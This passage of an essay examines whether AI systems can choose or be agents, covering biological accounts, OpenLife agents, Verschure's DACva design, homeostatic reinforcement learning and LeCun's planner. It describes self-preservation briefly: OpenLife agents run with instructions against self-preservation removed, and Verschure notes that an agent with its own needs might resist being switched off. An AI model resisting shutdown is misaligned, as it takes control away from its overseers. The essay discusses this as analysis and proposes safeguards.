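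A bacterium escapes the regress because it has receptors that respond to some nutrients and poisons and to almost nothing else. It has those receptors because natural selection eliminated bacteria with less useful ones, not because it worked out what was relevant. If selection can stop the regress for a bacterium, it is hard to see why training couldn't stop it for a network.

Recent models also judge what is relevant much better than the argument suggests. Jaeger wrote in 2023 that algorithms can't deal with ambiguity or common sense, and that researchers had made very little progress on such matters in 70 years. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) also denies that language models are agents, but it lists several tests of common sense that they have passed and notes that they can explain jokes. Someone who tells a chatbot that her flight leaves at six and her car won't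 start will probably get advice about taxis. Jaeger could reply that the people who wrote the training text had already settled what was relevant. That may explain how the models acquired the ability, but it doesn't show that they lack it.

He also says that an algorithm has access to the whole of its world. This fits a chess program, but OpenAI's agents didn't know how their scorer worked and had false beliefs about it. He would answer that everything reached them as tokens, in a format that people had fixed. But everything a person sees reaches her brain as nerve impulses, which is also a fixed format. He would reply that she grew her own eyes and nerves, whereas people built the agents' interfaces. With that reply, the argument about large and small worlds becomes the argument about self-production again.

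Part of Jaeger's argument doesn't depend on how well a model performs. He says nothing matters to an algorithm because it isn't alive and can't want or need anything. A model might always pick out what is relevant to the user even though nothing is relevant to the model itself. In the July 2026 Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, he still says organisms differ from algorithms because they can judge which problems are worth solving.

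### Why a robot body might not help

Jaeger argues that a model would not enter the large world even if engineers gave it cameras, legs and hands. In a robot, one interface turns light into numbers and another turns numbers into movement. People design both, so the program is as separate from the physical world as before.

A cell has no separation between software and hardware. Its DNA specifies the enzymes that read and copy the DNA, and those enzymes work only after they have folded in the fluid that the whole cell maintains. It is as if a computer program had to keep manufacturing the processor that runs it. By contrast, Jaeger points out that one can store an algorithm, erase it and reload it without affecting how well it works, and that an algorithm doesn't have to spend energy to persist.

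The fact that a machine can be stopped, stored and restarted doesn't by itself rule it out as an agent, since laboratories freeze bacteria for years and then revive them. But an active bacterium must keep rebuilding itself, and present robots don't do that. A robot that drives to a charging point when its battery is low keeps itself running, but it makes none of its parts.

### Three conditions for an agent

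Barandiaran and Almendros apply the biological view to ChatGPT using three conditions from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran and others, which treats them as jointly necessary and sufficient for agency.

| Condition | Bacterium | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| *Individuality*: the system produces or sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings | Its metabolism makes the membrane and the contents | Fails: people build and maintain it, and it is unclear whether "it" is the text, the network or the hardware |
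| *Normativity*: what the system needs in order to sustain itself determines what is good or bad for it | Sugar sustains it, and poison breaks it down | Fails: its standards come from losses and rewards that developers set, and it is never at risk of breaking down if it acts badly |
| *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is the source of what it does to its surroundings | It swims towards the sugar | Partly fails: a prompt sets it going, though a scaffold lets its own output steer what follows |

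The third condition separates acting from merely benefiting. When a nurse turns a patient over in bed, the movement benefits him, but he hasn't done anything. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that ChatGPT is an automaton that can hold a conversation, or a "library-that-talks".

Some of their evidence for the verdict on normativity is out of date. They say ChatGPT never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to look. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly claims that language models can't evaluate their own output without an outside signal, although it accepts that reinforcement learning captures an important part of normativity. But models that reason in writing now often notice and correct their errors without being prompted. METR also describes an agent that estimated its own chances and dropped a plan.

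But this shows only that a model can apply a standard. The standard may be someone else's, as when a proofreader applies her employer's. So losing this evidence doesn't overturn the verdict, which rests mainly on the claim that ChatGPT has nothing at stake.

### Levels of choice

Farnsworth (2017), in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, asks more directly about choice. He is a biologist, and he sets out six requirements for free will:

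1. There is a self to do the choosing.
2. More than one option has some chance of happening.
3. Something inside the agent picks among the options, and not at random.
4. The agent has a model of itself, which it uses to work out what would follow from each possible response.
5. It evaluates those futures by a goal that it has generated internally.
6. For "deep" free will, it makes choices of this kind on at least two levels, so that it also chooses what to want.

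For the second requirement, he relies on List's argument that a deterministic system can have several futures open at the level of the agent. He thinks a computer could do all the calculating for the later requirements. It would need one program to list the possible responses, another to predict where each would lead, and a third to pick the best result.

The obstacle for robots is the first requirement. Farnsworth says that a self must be a *Kantian whole*, a system whose parts each depend on the whole for their existence. The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant's definition of an organised whole. A simple chemical example would have two molecules, A and B, which both form from raw materials in their surroundings. Each forms only when the other is there to speed up the reaction. If B disappears, no new A forms to replace what breaks down, so A soon disappears too. A Mars rover isn't like this,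 because people gathered its materials, assembled it and gave it its goals. Farnsworth says the rover and its design team together seem to form a closed system, but the rover alone does not.

Farnsworth counts the levels of choice with a number, N. A bacterium that swims towards sugar has an N of 1, because it pursues more sugar but can't change the internal settings that govern the search, such as how long it tumbles. If it could adjust those settings by a plan of its own, N would be 2. A man who wants whisky and drinks it is free on one level, or on two if he can also think about the consequences and overrule the desire. Farnsworth thinks that most or all vertebrates reach the second level. He suspects that a single cell can't do the computing this requires, in which case a bacterium has a self but still can't choose.

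Farnsworth accepts that an agent's highest goal, however many levels of goals it has, always comes from chance, natural selection or design, and never from the agent's free choice. This makes his fifth requirement harder to apply. If a dog's goals count as internally generated even though natural selection supplied the highest one, then having a highest goal that came from outside can't disqualify a robot. He answers that the dog carries the goal in a body that built itself. It isn't obvious why building its own body should make an inherited goal more the dog's own.

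### People who choose against survival

People go on hunger strike, or run into burning houses to save strangers. These look like some of the clearest choices anyone makes, but they are puzzling if goals come from the need to stay alive.

Jaeger addresses this in a footnote. He says that most self-sacrifice among organisms helps their offspring, relatives or other members of their species, so evolution can explain it. He treats suicide as a curious exception and remarks that overcoming the instinct to survive takes considerable effort. His account may explain why creatures like us exist, but it doesn't explain how a hunger striker's goal comes from her own need to stay alive, since she is acting against that need.

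Barandiaran and Almendros have a better answer, which is that metabolism is only one kind of self-maintenance and habits can provide another. A habit grows stronger each time someone acts on it and fades if she stops. Habits also support one another. A woman who runs every morning goes to bed early, which makes it easier to run. A network of habits like this keeps itself going and gives her an identity with its own norms. Their example is a philosopher who struggles to get a paper right because she identifies herself as a philosopher, a motive that has little to do with staying alive. The hunger striker may likewise be preserving the identity her habits have given her.

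This makes the theory much more believable as an account of people, but it weakens the case for a difference in kind. If a network of habits can ground goals that go against the needs of the body, it is no longer clear why the network must belong to a living body. They could answer that human habits grow out of a living brain and depend on it. That is true, but it doesn't show that all habits must. They argue that ChatGPT had no such network because answering a question left no trace inside the model, but that was due to how companies ran their models, which could be changed.

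### Would an artificial self-maintainer count?

People who hold the biological view disagree about this. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) distinguishes a strong version, which ties autonomy to metabolism, from a softer one that allows synthetic forms of self-maintenance.

Jaeger accepts that a program can imitate autopoiesis. The mathematician John von Neumann designed patterns that reproduce themselves on a grid, and other researchers have written programs that change their own rules. But Jaeger thinks no algorithm can fully capture an organism, and he cites mathematical arguments for this by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen and others. Even if those arguments are right, they don't show that choosing requires whatever a simulation leaves out. A simulation might fail to predict how a species will evolve over a million years and still reproduce exactly how an animal picks a path.

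A simpler objection is that a simulated stomach doesn't digest anything, though a simulated calculator does add. If choosing means weighing alternatives by a goal, it is like adding, and simulating it would be choosing. If it also requires that something be at stake for the chooser, it may be more like digesting. Much of the disagreement between functionalists and defenders of the biological view is about whether choosing requires such a stake, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would settle it.

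A physical machine that built and repaired its own parts would avoid the objection about stomachs, because its decay and repairs would be real. Farnsworth does not rule out free will in a synthetic robot. Jaeger says an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware to suit its own goals, which would take a new kind of computer and much more adaptable materials. He expects artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, to come out of a biological laboratory.

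The biological view gives less support to the algorithm claim than its defenders' language suggests. Jaeger says that no purely algorithmic system could be an agent, even inside a robot, but many of his reasons concern computers that keep software apart from hardware. On Farnsworth's account, a robot that built itself could run ordinary programs. The view does support the training claim if choice requires a goal that comes from self-production, because adjusting a network's parameters doesn't make its chips grow or repair themselves. It supports the architecture claim less directly, because it requires a different relation between the network and its hardware, which rearranging the network's layers wouldn't supply.

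### What memory and long-running agents change

The verdicts of 2023 and 2024 were mostly about chatbots that kept little or no memory between conversations and acted only when someone typed. Researchers have since run agents with persistent memory for weeks.

Some accounts of agency give great weight to whether an agent keeps itself alive, but *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) deliberately leaves out any requirement that an agent be alive or conscious. In its model, an agent's actions depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, what it can do, and its surroundings, and the actions affect these in turn. A cat that has learned to push mugs off tables fits this description, but a single-celled organism doesn't, because its reactions seem to depend on its kind and not on its own experience. The model therefore excludes the bacterium,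 which Barandiaran and Almendros treat as a prime example of an agent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that the language models of the time weren't agents either, but thought that a suitable combination of memory and tools could produce one.

Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, tried to give such agents something to lose. They ran six of them on the open internet for about twelve weeks without assigned tasks. Each agent has a long-term memory and files that describe its identity and how it acts. The scaffold loads these files each time the agent wakes, and the agent can rewrite them. Every call to the model draws on a fixed monthly budget, and the researchers count running out as death. They also removed default instructions that discouraged self-preservation.

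Early on, one agent woke every five minutes through the night and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it named itself sami and rewrote its description of itself around a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". This is weak evidence of a self. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents often write about the gap between sessions. It attributes such writing to the demands of keeping up a role over time rather than to any awakening.

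OpenLife changes the three verdicts by different amounts. Its agents start running on a schedule that they can now set themselves, so they depend much less on prompts than ChatGPT did and come closer to interactional asymmetry. They gain less in individuality. An agent's actions leave traces in files that shape its later actions, but it makes neither the model nor the servers, and people created its accounts and repaired its failures.

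Hardly anything has changed on normativity, because the budget is a rule the researchers made. If they dropped it and paid the bills themselves, an agent with an empty budget would run just as well, whereas nobody can keep a bacterium alive without food by changing a rule. Masumori and colleagues don't claim to have created artificial life, and they describe the run as a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment.

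*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) focuses on individuality. Suzuki computed the 416 weights of a small network from a secret cryptographic key and ran the network on a test version of Solana, a blockchain (a public record that many computers check). The blockchain rejects any step that a different network tries to take in the agent's name, and in an extended version it also charges the agent every cycle. It is therefore much clearer what counts as the agent here than it is with ChatGPT. But the weights never change, and whoever runs the host computer can still halt the agent. So a machine can be a distinct and lasting individual without producing itself, although the biological condition of individuality combines the two.

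Memory may matter more for the kind of self-maintenance that consists of habits. In OpenLife, a background process reviews an agent's actions and their results, and writes recurring changes into the agent's policy file. The agent reads the file when it next wakes, so a way of acting that it has repeated may become more likely to recur. Habits sustain themselves in roughly this way, and the process doesn't require a metabolism. Researchers could test whether such a loop gives the agent a norm of its own by offering it an easier way of working that pays better and seeing whether it gives up any of its budget to keep the old one.

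## What would a machine designed to choose look like?

Engineers built most of the systems discussed so far for other purposes, such as predicting text or playing *Minecraft*, and people then asked whether those systems also choose. A few researchers instead start by deciding what a system would need in order to choose, then design one to meet those requirements.

Paul Verschure's two papers from November 2026 contain the most detailed recent design. He models it on the brain, which he considers the only system known to have the kind of freedom he wants to explain. But he describes the design as an arrangement of functions that could also work in other materials, so he does not support the algorithm claim. His view is closer to the architecture claim, that a machine able to choose would need its parts arranged differently from those of today's machines.

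### Six capacities and a lost wallet

In *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, Verschure (2026) breaks free will down into six capacities. He arrived at them by going through the history of philosophy and asking, for each theory, how an agent would go wrong if it lacked something the theory left out. RUVID explains them with his example of a person who finds a lost wallet while hurrying to work.

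| Capacity | In the wallet example | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling | She pictures the owner discovering the loss, though the owner is nowhere in sight | She only reacts to what is in front of her |
| Endogenous drive | She has needs of her own, so it matters to her that returning the wallet may make her late | Something outside her has to supply every aim |
| Leeway | She thinks of several things to do, such as looking for the owner, going to the police or posting a notice | Only one course of action ever occurs to her |
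| Normative self-governance | She works out what other people would expect, and holds back from taking the cash | She acts on her desires without judging them |
| Diachronic integrity | Her decision fits commitments that she has kept for years, such as being honest | Her aims dissolve at the next distraction |
| Experiential ownership | She recognises the decision as hers | She acts, but can't tell what she did from what merely happened |

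These add up to far more than choice in the modest sense, so a machine could fail to meet Verschure's specification and still choose. A man who pockets the cash without a thought for the owner has still chosen to do so, although he falls short on normative self-governance. The chess program's comparison of moves seems to involve a little decoupling and a little leeway. Verschure would grant it some decoupling but no leeway, because he requires the alternatives to come from the agent's own history and needs.

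He also thinks an agent can have too much of a capacity. Someone who gives weight only to other people's approval is a sycophant, while someone who gives it hardly any weight is a psychopath. Unlimited leeway resembles psychosis, in which a person generates possibilities that are no longer constrained by what she knows. On this account, freedom requires these capacities to stay within a range, and an engineer could build a machine that exceeds it.

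### Five layers of control

The companion paper, Verschure's *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* (2026), turns the six capacities into a design called DACva, short for the Distributed Adaptive Control theory of volition and agency. It has five layers:

- The *somatic* layer is the body or its equivalent, with its sensors, its means of acting and its needs.
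- The *reactive* layer links needs and stimuli to fixed responses. It makes the woman jump back from a speeding bicycle.
- The *adaptive* layer learns which events predict which others, for example that a bell means a tram is coming.
- The *contextual* layer learns what follows from the agent's own actions, and stores sequences of past experience.
- The *reflective* layer models other people and the agent itself, and works out the norms among them.

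Each step in a stored sequence combines what the agent perceived, how good or bad things were for it, and what it did. Together the sequences form a causal model of the agent and its surroundings. Verschure wants more from this world model than engineers usually do. It has to include other people's hidden intentions and represent everything in relation to the agent's own needs. A tram timetable would appear in it as a way of getting to work and not just as a list of times.

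To understand someone else, the agent runs its own machinery on the other person's situation. It then runs the same machinery on itself, which gives it a model of itself that is separate from its actual state and can differ from it. For example, the woman may think of herself as honest and then find the banknotes in her pocket.

Verschure argues from mathematics that computing power alone isn't enough for dealing with other people. Suppose two agents each see only part of the situation, and we ask whether any joint plan would earn them a certain reward within a fixed number of moves. Computer scientists have proved that this problem is NEXP-complete, so the time needed to find an exact answer can grow enormously as the problem gets larger. Verschure concludes that evolution replaced it with an easier problem, in which animals assume that others have goals and settle for a plan that is good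 enough.

This is a reason to doubt that scale will yield perfect social reasoning. But trained networks, like brains, produce approximate answers, so the argument gives no reason to think that larger models will fail at what brains can do.

### From several plans to one action

At the centre of DACva is a cycle that Verschure writes as a single function:

$$(\Xi, \xi^{*}, a) = \mathrm{CESP}(\Psi, u)$$

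Here $\Psi$ is the agent's whole state, including its needs and memories, and $u$ is what it now senses in its surroundings and its body. The cycle produces a set of candidate plans $\Xi$, the plan $\xi^{*}$ to which the agent commits, and an action $a$. The letters CESP stand for its four stages:

1. *Compression*. The agent reduces its present situation to a short code and uses it to recall related pieces of past experience. These are the first candidates.
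2. *Expansion*. It extends the candidates step by step with its causal model, and can combine old pieces into a sequence that it has never lived through.
3. *Selection*. The candidates compete until one leads.
4. *Projection*. The agent checks the leading plan. If the plan passes every check, the agent acts on it. If not, it goes back to expansion.

The agent limits itself to a set number of steps. If no plan has passed by then, it takes no deliberate action, and the lower layers carry on by habit and reflex. After an action, the agent stores the result. If a plan made things worse, the agent gives it a negative mark in memory, which counts against that plan next time.

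The alternatives don't come from a random draw. Verschure proposes a network that runs close to instability, where a small difference in the starting point leads it to a different option next. The order in which it visits options then depends on its state and its history, and an identical agent in an identical situation would visit the same ones. He measures leeway as

$$\mathcal{L} = B_0 \cdot \Lambda(\Delta_0), \qquad B_0 = \frac{H(p_0)}{\log N}$$

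$N$ is the number of candidates that the agent can hold at once. $H(p_0)$ is the entropy of the agent's activity, which is highest when the activity is spread evenly over the candidates. $\Lambda$ is how far expansion carries the agent from where it began, and $\Delta_0$ is a setting that controls this distance. Suppose the agent can hold four candidates. If it spreads its activity evenly over all four, the breadth $B_0$ is 1. If it splits its activity evenly between two, $B_0$ is log 2 ÷ log 4, or 0.5. If all its activity is on one candidate, $B_0$ is 0, and the agent has no leeway however far it explores.

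This process is deterministic, so it won't satisfy someone who thinks that choosing requires more than one physically possible future. Verschure answers that leeway is a property of the process that produces the options, not a fact about what could have happened. On this account, leeway is at least something we can look for inside a machine.

### When a plan is good enough

To value a plan, the agent predicts how much the plan would relieve each of its needs. It adds these predictions up in two separate channels, one that favours approach, $A^+$, and one that favours avoidance, $A^-$. From these it computes the net drive $\bar{A}$ and the conflict $C$:

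$$\bar{A} = A^+ - A^-, \qquad C = \min(A^+, A^-)$$

The agent commits only if

$$|\bar{A}| \ge \theta_0 + \eta\, C$$

where $\theta_0$ is a basic threshold and $\eta$ sets how far conflict raises it. The table works this through for the wallet, with invented values and with $\theta_0$ at 0.3 and $\eta$ at 0.5.

| Plan | Approach | Avoidance | Net drive | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
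| Take the wallet to its owner, with time to spare | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | Act |
| Take the wallet to its owner, when already late | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.50 | Think again |
| Leave it at the shop next door, when already late | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.35 | Act |

Being late hurts the first plan twice, since it lowers the net drive and raises the threshold. The woman goes back to expansion and comes up with the shop. (A large negative value would also pass, because the formula ignores the sign. She would then commit to keeping away.)

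At this point, the plan's parts must also be consistent with each other, and the agent's predictions about similar plans must have been accurate enough in the past. The agent tracks how much it trusts its whole causal model, and it acts on its deliberations only while that trust is above a threshold. Trust falls faster than it recovers. For example, a bad surprise that moves trust halfway from 0.8 to 0.2 leaves it at 0.5. If each later success closes a tenth of the gap back to 0.8, the first raises it only to 0.53. Verschure explains this difference by saying that relying on a bad model can be fatal, while doubting a good one only wastes time.

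Other people enter through a weight $\beta$. The agent values a plan separately for its own physical needs and for its social needs, and then mixes the two:

$$A^{\pm} = (1-\beta)\,A^{\pm}_{\text{phys}} + \beta\,A^{\pm}_{\text{soc}}$$

If returning the wallet has a physical approach value of 0.1 and a social approach value of 0.9, the mixture is 0.7 when $\beta$ is 0.75 but only 0.3 when $\beta$ is 0.25. The social part covers how others would react and how the owner is likely to feel. Verschure insists on both; an agent that cared only about others' reactions would be a skilled manipulator.

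This is how he explains people who choose against their own survival. His main example is Noor Inayat Khan, a British wireless operator in occupied Paris who refused an offer of evacuation in 1943, kept transmitting, and died at Dachau. In DACva, $\beta$ can never reach 0 or 1, so an agent always gives its own survival some weight, but a social need can outweigh it.

The formulas are less certain than the ideas behind them. Verschure presents each as one candidate that meets his requirements, and others would meet them too. For instance, he multiplies breadth by reach so that leeway is zero if either is zero, but taking the smaller of the two would have the same effect. Multiplying gives an agent with a breadth of 0.9 and a reach of 0.3 more leeway than one with 0.5 for both (0.27 against 0.25), while taking the smaller number gives it less (0.3 against 0.5). So we can't yet conclude much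 from small differences in a score.

Some of the scores are also odd. Suppose a woman is so honest that she thinks only of handing in the wallet. With one candidate, she has zero leeway, and Verschure also sets her diachronic integrity for that decision to zero because she had no options to narrow down. A colleague who is tempted by the cash but decides against taking it could score well on both. Most of us would say the first woman has more integrity. Verschure could reply that he also assesses integrity across separate occasions, where her long record would count.

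### What exists so far

Nobody has built DACva to this specification, as Verschure says. Its twelve equations also describe a brain mechanism that researchers have not yet confirmed in detail.

Verschure does have an older theory to build on, Distributed Adaptive Control, which he has worked on for about three decades. He counts more than 370 studies derived from it, including work with robots that store sequences of actions and reuse them to reach a goal. RUVID reports that rehabilitation methods based on it have treated thousands of people after strokes. This is evidence that the theory is useful, but a therapy's success doesn't show that a machine with the same layers would choose. In a 2019 conference abstract, Verschure announced preliminary data on an earlier version of the theory of volition, from epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains, and mentioned an implementation in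 an embodied AI system. DACva is a later and fuller design.

A new project, ADA-Collab, aims to build DACva into AI agents. Models that process both images and text will handle perception and suggest possibilities, while a separate core regulates the agent's needs and learns norms from experience. Verschure plans to compare this design with a system that gets its rules from outside. He expects the two to behave equally well in simple situations but to differ more as social situations become more complicated. If the comparison shows the opposite, he says, his theory is wrong.

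### A reward for getting less hungry

A much simpler proposal deals only with drive. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer decides which events earn a reward. Around 2011 the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, in which the reward depends on the state of the agent's body. The agent has a set point, such as a healthy level of blood sugar, and the reward is the amount by which an action reduces its distance from that point:

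$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

Suppose the set point is 10 and the present level is 6, so the distance is 4. A meal worth 3 raises the level to 9 and cuts the distance to 1, which earns a reward of 3. A second, identical meal raises the level to 12, which is more than the agent needs. The distance grows from 1 to 2, so the reward is −1.

An agent that earned one point for every meal would never stop eating. A homeostatic agent can't even profit by starving itself first. If it starts at its set point, lets its level fall by 3 and then eats, it loses 3 and gains 3. In reinforcement learning later rewards usually count for a little less. If each step's delay reduces a reward to 90% of its value, the detour earns −3 + 2.7, or −0.3. The general result follows from adding up the rewards, with $\gamma$ as the discount (0.9 in this example):

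$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

The starting distance $D_0$ is fixed, so the machine can get more reward only by keeping the later distances small. Seeking reward is therefore the same as staying close to the set point.

With several needs, $D$ becomes a combined distance. An agent that needs both food and water will go to the river when it is thirsty and to the orchard when it is hungry, without anyone rewriting its reward. This resembles an animal's motivation more than a fixed list of rewards does. But it is a theory of reward, and it doesn't make an agent compare options. An agent could learn by trial and error to walk to the river whenever it is thirsty, without representing the orchard as an alternative. To choose, it would also need to predict where each path leads.

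Verschure uses almost the same quantity. He measures an agent's efficacy by the share of its deficit it removes, which for the first meal is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. He wants to give credit only for relief the agent brings about, so being fed by someone else shouldn't count. He also refuses to reduce motivation to a single reward. If one number combined how much the agent values a meal with how far away the meal is, the agent couldn't tell a feast across town from a biscuit within reach.

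*On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) goes further and calls biologically inspired costs and rewards "precisely half the story". It argues that living things fundamentally maximise entropy, not reward, within the limits that their structure imposes, and that those limits play the part of a reward. It equates this with minimising a quantity called free energy. Verschure thinks the principle behind action is staying viable. He rejects free energy for that role because he thinks it is a measure that an outside observer applies, not one that guides the agent itself. Both views imply that an engineer who adds a hunger variable to a program has copied only part of what makes an animal act.

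### LeCun's planner

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, set out another design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The design has a part that perceives the present situation, a world model that predicts the results of each action, and an actor that proposes sequences of actions. Another module scores how bad the predicted results are, and the actor searches for the sequence with the lowest total score. The machine takes the first action or two and then plans again.

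For example, a delivery robot might predict penalties of 1, 1 and 6 over the next three steps of a short route, because its battery will be nearly empty at the end. For a longer route past a charger, it might predict penalties of 3, 2 and 1. The robot chooses in the modest sense when it takes the longer route because the total is 6 rather than 8, even though the first step is worse.

The cost has two components. The *intrinsic cost* measures something like discomfort, for example from damage or low energy, and learning can't alter it. The *critic* learns to predict future intrinsic cost. If the robot has run out of power in a distant corridor, it could learn to avoid that corridor without being told to. So it can acquire new aims, but only ones that help reduce the intrinsic cost.

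LeCun has argued for years that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, partly because text leaves out most of what a child learns by looking and touching. He also argues that errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, a 100-token answer has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of staying on course, and a 500-token answer has less than a 1% chance.

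The arithmetic is right, but models that reason in writing often recover from their errors. Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* mentions that AI agents have recently solved some famous open problems in mathematics, which would hardly be possible if their errors kept piling up. LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better. Neither point is directly about choice, since a system could still make choices even if it made bad ones for lack of common sense.

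Researchers have built part of his design. In June 2025 Meta, where LeCun then worked, released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of recordings of robots, it could guide robot arms in laboratories it had no data from. A person supplied a picture of the desired result, such as a cup in a new position. The system then compared possible movements by how close each would bring it to matching the picture. It worked for simple tasks such as picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere.

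This is a comparison of predicted futures, which researchers have not yet shown in a language model writing rhymes. But the comparison involved no discomfort or need, and the goal came from the picture. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and started a company to develop world models further.

### A language model as one module

Arlindo Oliveira and colleagues in Lisbon agree with LeCun that a language model is not enough, but DeepThought, the architecture they proposed in 2023, keeps one as a component. They argue that a language model's internal structure and its small, short-lived state can't support motives or agency. They therefore connect the model to other modules, following a plan drawn from three theories about the brain.

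The first is the theory of complementary learning systems, in which the brain has one memory system that records single events quickly and another that extracts general patterns slowly. The second is global workspace theory, in which many specialised processes run side by side and compete, and whatever wins becomes available to all the rest. The third is attention schema theory, in which the brain keeps a simplified model of what it is attending to, which helps it control its attention.

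Suppose a household robot of this kind has to clean a kitchen. Its language module might generate a plan that starts with the floor. Its event memory might retrieve a record that someone is coming to repair the sink this afternoon, and if that memory won the competition, the planning module could use it to put the floor off until the evening. The reason for the decision would then be spread over several modules, so examining the language module alone wouldn't reveal it.

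Oliveira and colleagues expect such a system to show something like self-motivation. DeepThought is a proposal, though, and none of the three theories is about where motives come from. They explain how a system could remember an aim, keep attending to it and use it to make a decision. A builder would still have to supply the first aim through a cost function, a set point or, as with Voyager, a prompt.

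### Who stands behind the goals?

Information Age proposes a strict standard for agency, under which a computer program counts as an agent only if "no human is required to stand behind its goals". It compares the sub-goals of AI agents to running past a defender in football, which has no point unless the player is trying to score.

By this standard, every design here has a problem. Someone has to write the 10 into the homeostatic agent's program. LeCun's engineers would write the intrinsic cost. In DACva, a builder would have to fix the weights of the needs and the limits on $\beta$, which genes set in an animal.

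The usual reply is that our own set points came from evolution, but this works only if the machine resembles us in some other way that matters.

Verschure thinks the resemblance lies in having a deficit of one's own. He says an agent pursuing a supplied reward lacks endogenous drive, however clever it is. He looks for a drive that disappears when the need is met and returns when the need does, whatever happens to the reward. He doesn't require a biological body, or even a physical one, and says a system that runs entirely on computer networks could qualify, but "only if the deficit it regulates is its own".

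But Keramati and Gutkin's formula produces exactly that pattern. A few lines of code with a variable called "energy" would show a drive that fades at 10 and comes back at 6. Like the budget in OpenLife, the variable would matter only because somebody had added a rule. So we can use the pattern to distinguish a need from a reward, but not to distinguish a real need from a variable named after one.

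The need would be real only if something in the machine failed when the variable left its range, as happens when a robot's battery runs out. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio suggested in 2019 that engineers build robots from soft materials that can tear, with sensors throughout, so that a robot would have a body to protect. Such a robot would have some of the self-maintenance that the biological view requires.

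LeCun instead replies that fixed goals are an advantage. He makes the intrinsic cost unchangeable partly to keep the machine from drifting into bad behaviour, and he has since recommended building in further objectives as safety limits. The objection doesn't count against his project, because he isn't trying to make a machine whose deepest goals are its own. But it does mean that his machine would have choice without much autonomy.

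Verschure points out that an agent with real needs, like the one he designed, would experience being switched off as a threat and might resist. Any norm it had learned would be one value among others, so a strong enough need could outweigh the norm. He would put a stop command and certain norms into the part of the agent that learning can't change, and let whoever deploys the machine set them.

People have a fixed part too, since nobody can decide to stop needing water. But the farmer's daughter who would rather teach can reconsider the norms her parents taught her, and this ability was largely what made her aims look like her own. If an agent's deployer had fixed a norm so that learning couldn't change it, the agent could have every other capacity on Verschure's list and still be unable to reconsider that norm.

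## Could today's models become such a machine without a new architecture?

DACva and LeCun's planner both have parts that a language model lacks, such as a separate module for predicting the results of actions. But those parts may not be necessary. If a present model could do their work after different training, or with different software around it, then the claim that choosing requires a new architecture would be false.

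The answer depends largely on what "architecture" covers. In *DeepThought*, Oliveira, Figueiredo and colleagues (2023) doubt that scaling up a language model will give it agency, mainly because it keeps no lasting state between conversations.

That was a fair description of most chatbots in 2023, but it is about how companies ran the network, not how its parts were connected. An engineer can save the text in a file and load it the next day, or continue training the model, without rearranging the connections. If attaching a file to a network counts as giving it a new architecture, then most AI agents already have one, and the claim that a new architecture is needed becomes much less interesting.

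Even DeepThought needs a new architecture for only some of its abilities. Oliveira and colleagues would motivate it by rewarding actions that improve its predictions about the world, which is a kind of curiosity. This reward is a training signal, so engineers could try it on an ordinary network.

### Answering at once and working step by step

Nearly all large language models use the transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates the numbers held for every token using the numbers for earlier tokens. Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time, so a long text passes through no more layers than a short one.

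This matters for problems that seem to need one step after another. Suppose there are five cups in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 2. Someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 4, then 4 and 1, then 3 and 5, then 1 and 5. The ball moves to position 4, then to 1, stays there during the third swap and ends up at 5. A person would work through a thousand swaps in order, but a model that has to answer at once must compute the result in a fixed number of layers.

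Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from earlier proofs that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that circuits of simple components can solve with a fixed number of layers, even if the layers get wider as the input gets longer. Most computer scientists believe that following the five cups is outside this class, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, every transformer that answers in one pass will fail on some sufficiently long lists, whatever its size and training. A model with more layers can handle longer lists, but it will also have a limit.

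Now suppose the model can write down the ball's position after each swap, for example "4, 1, 1, 5". It then needs only the last number and the next swap to produce the next number. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from different amounts of writing.

| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of *n* tokens | When *n* is 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
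| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | About 10 | Little more, and probably not whether one-way railway lines connect two stations |
| About *n* | About 1,000 | The cups, and anything else that requires keeping track of a fixed number of states |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | A million for *n*² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n* |

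*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) proves that transformers can simulate any Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, if there is no limit on how much they can write. This means they can run any algorithm. At each step, the transformer writes one token that records what has changed, including the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved, instead of copying out the whole tape. To find out what is on a particular square, the transformer looks back for the most recent token that recorded a change to it.

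The proofs idealise the network a little. For example, they assume it can give some earlier tokens equal attention and ignore the rest completely, and they slightly alter how it rescales its numbers. But the gain between rows of the table comes from letting the model write, not from making it larger.

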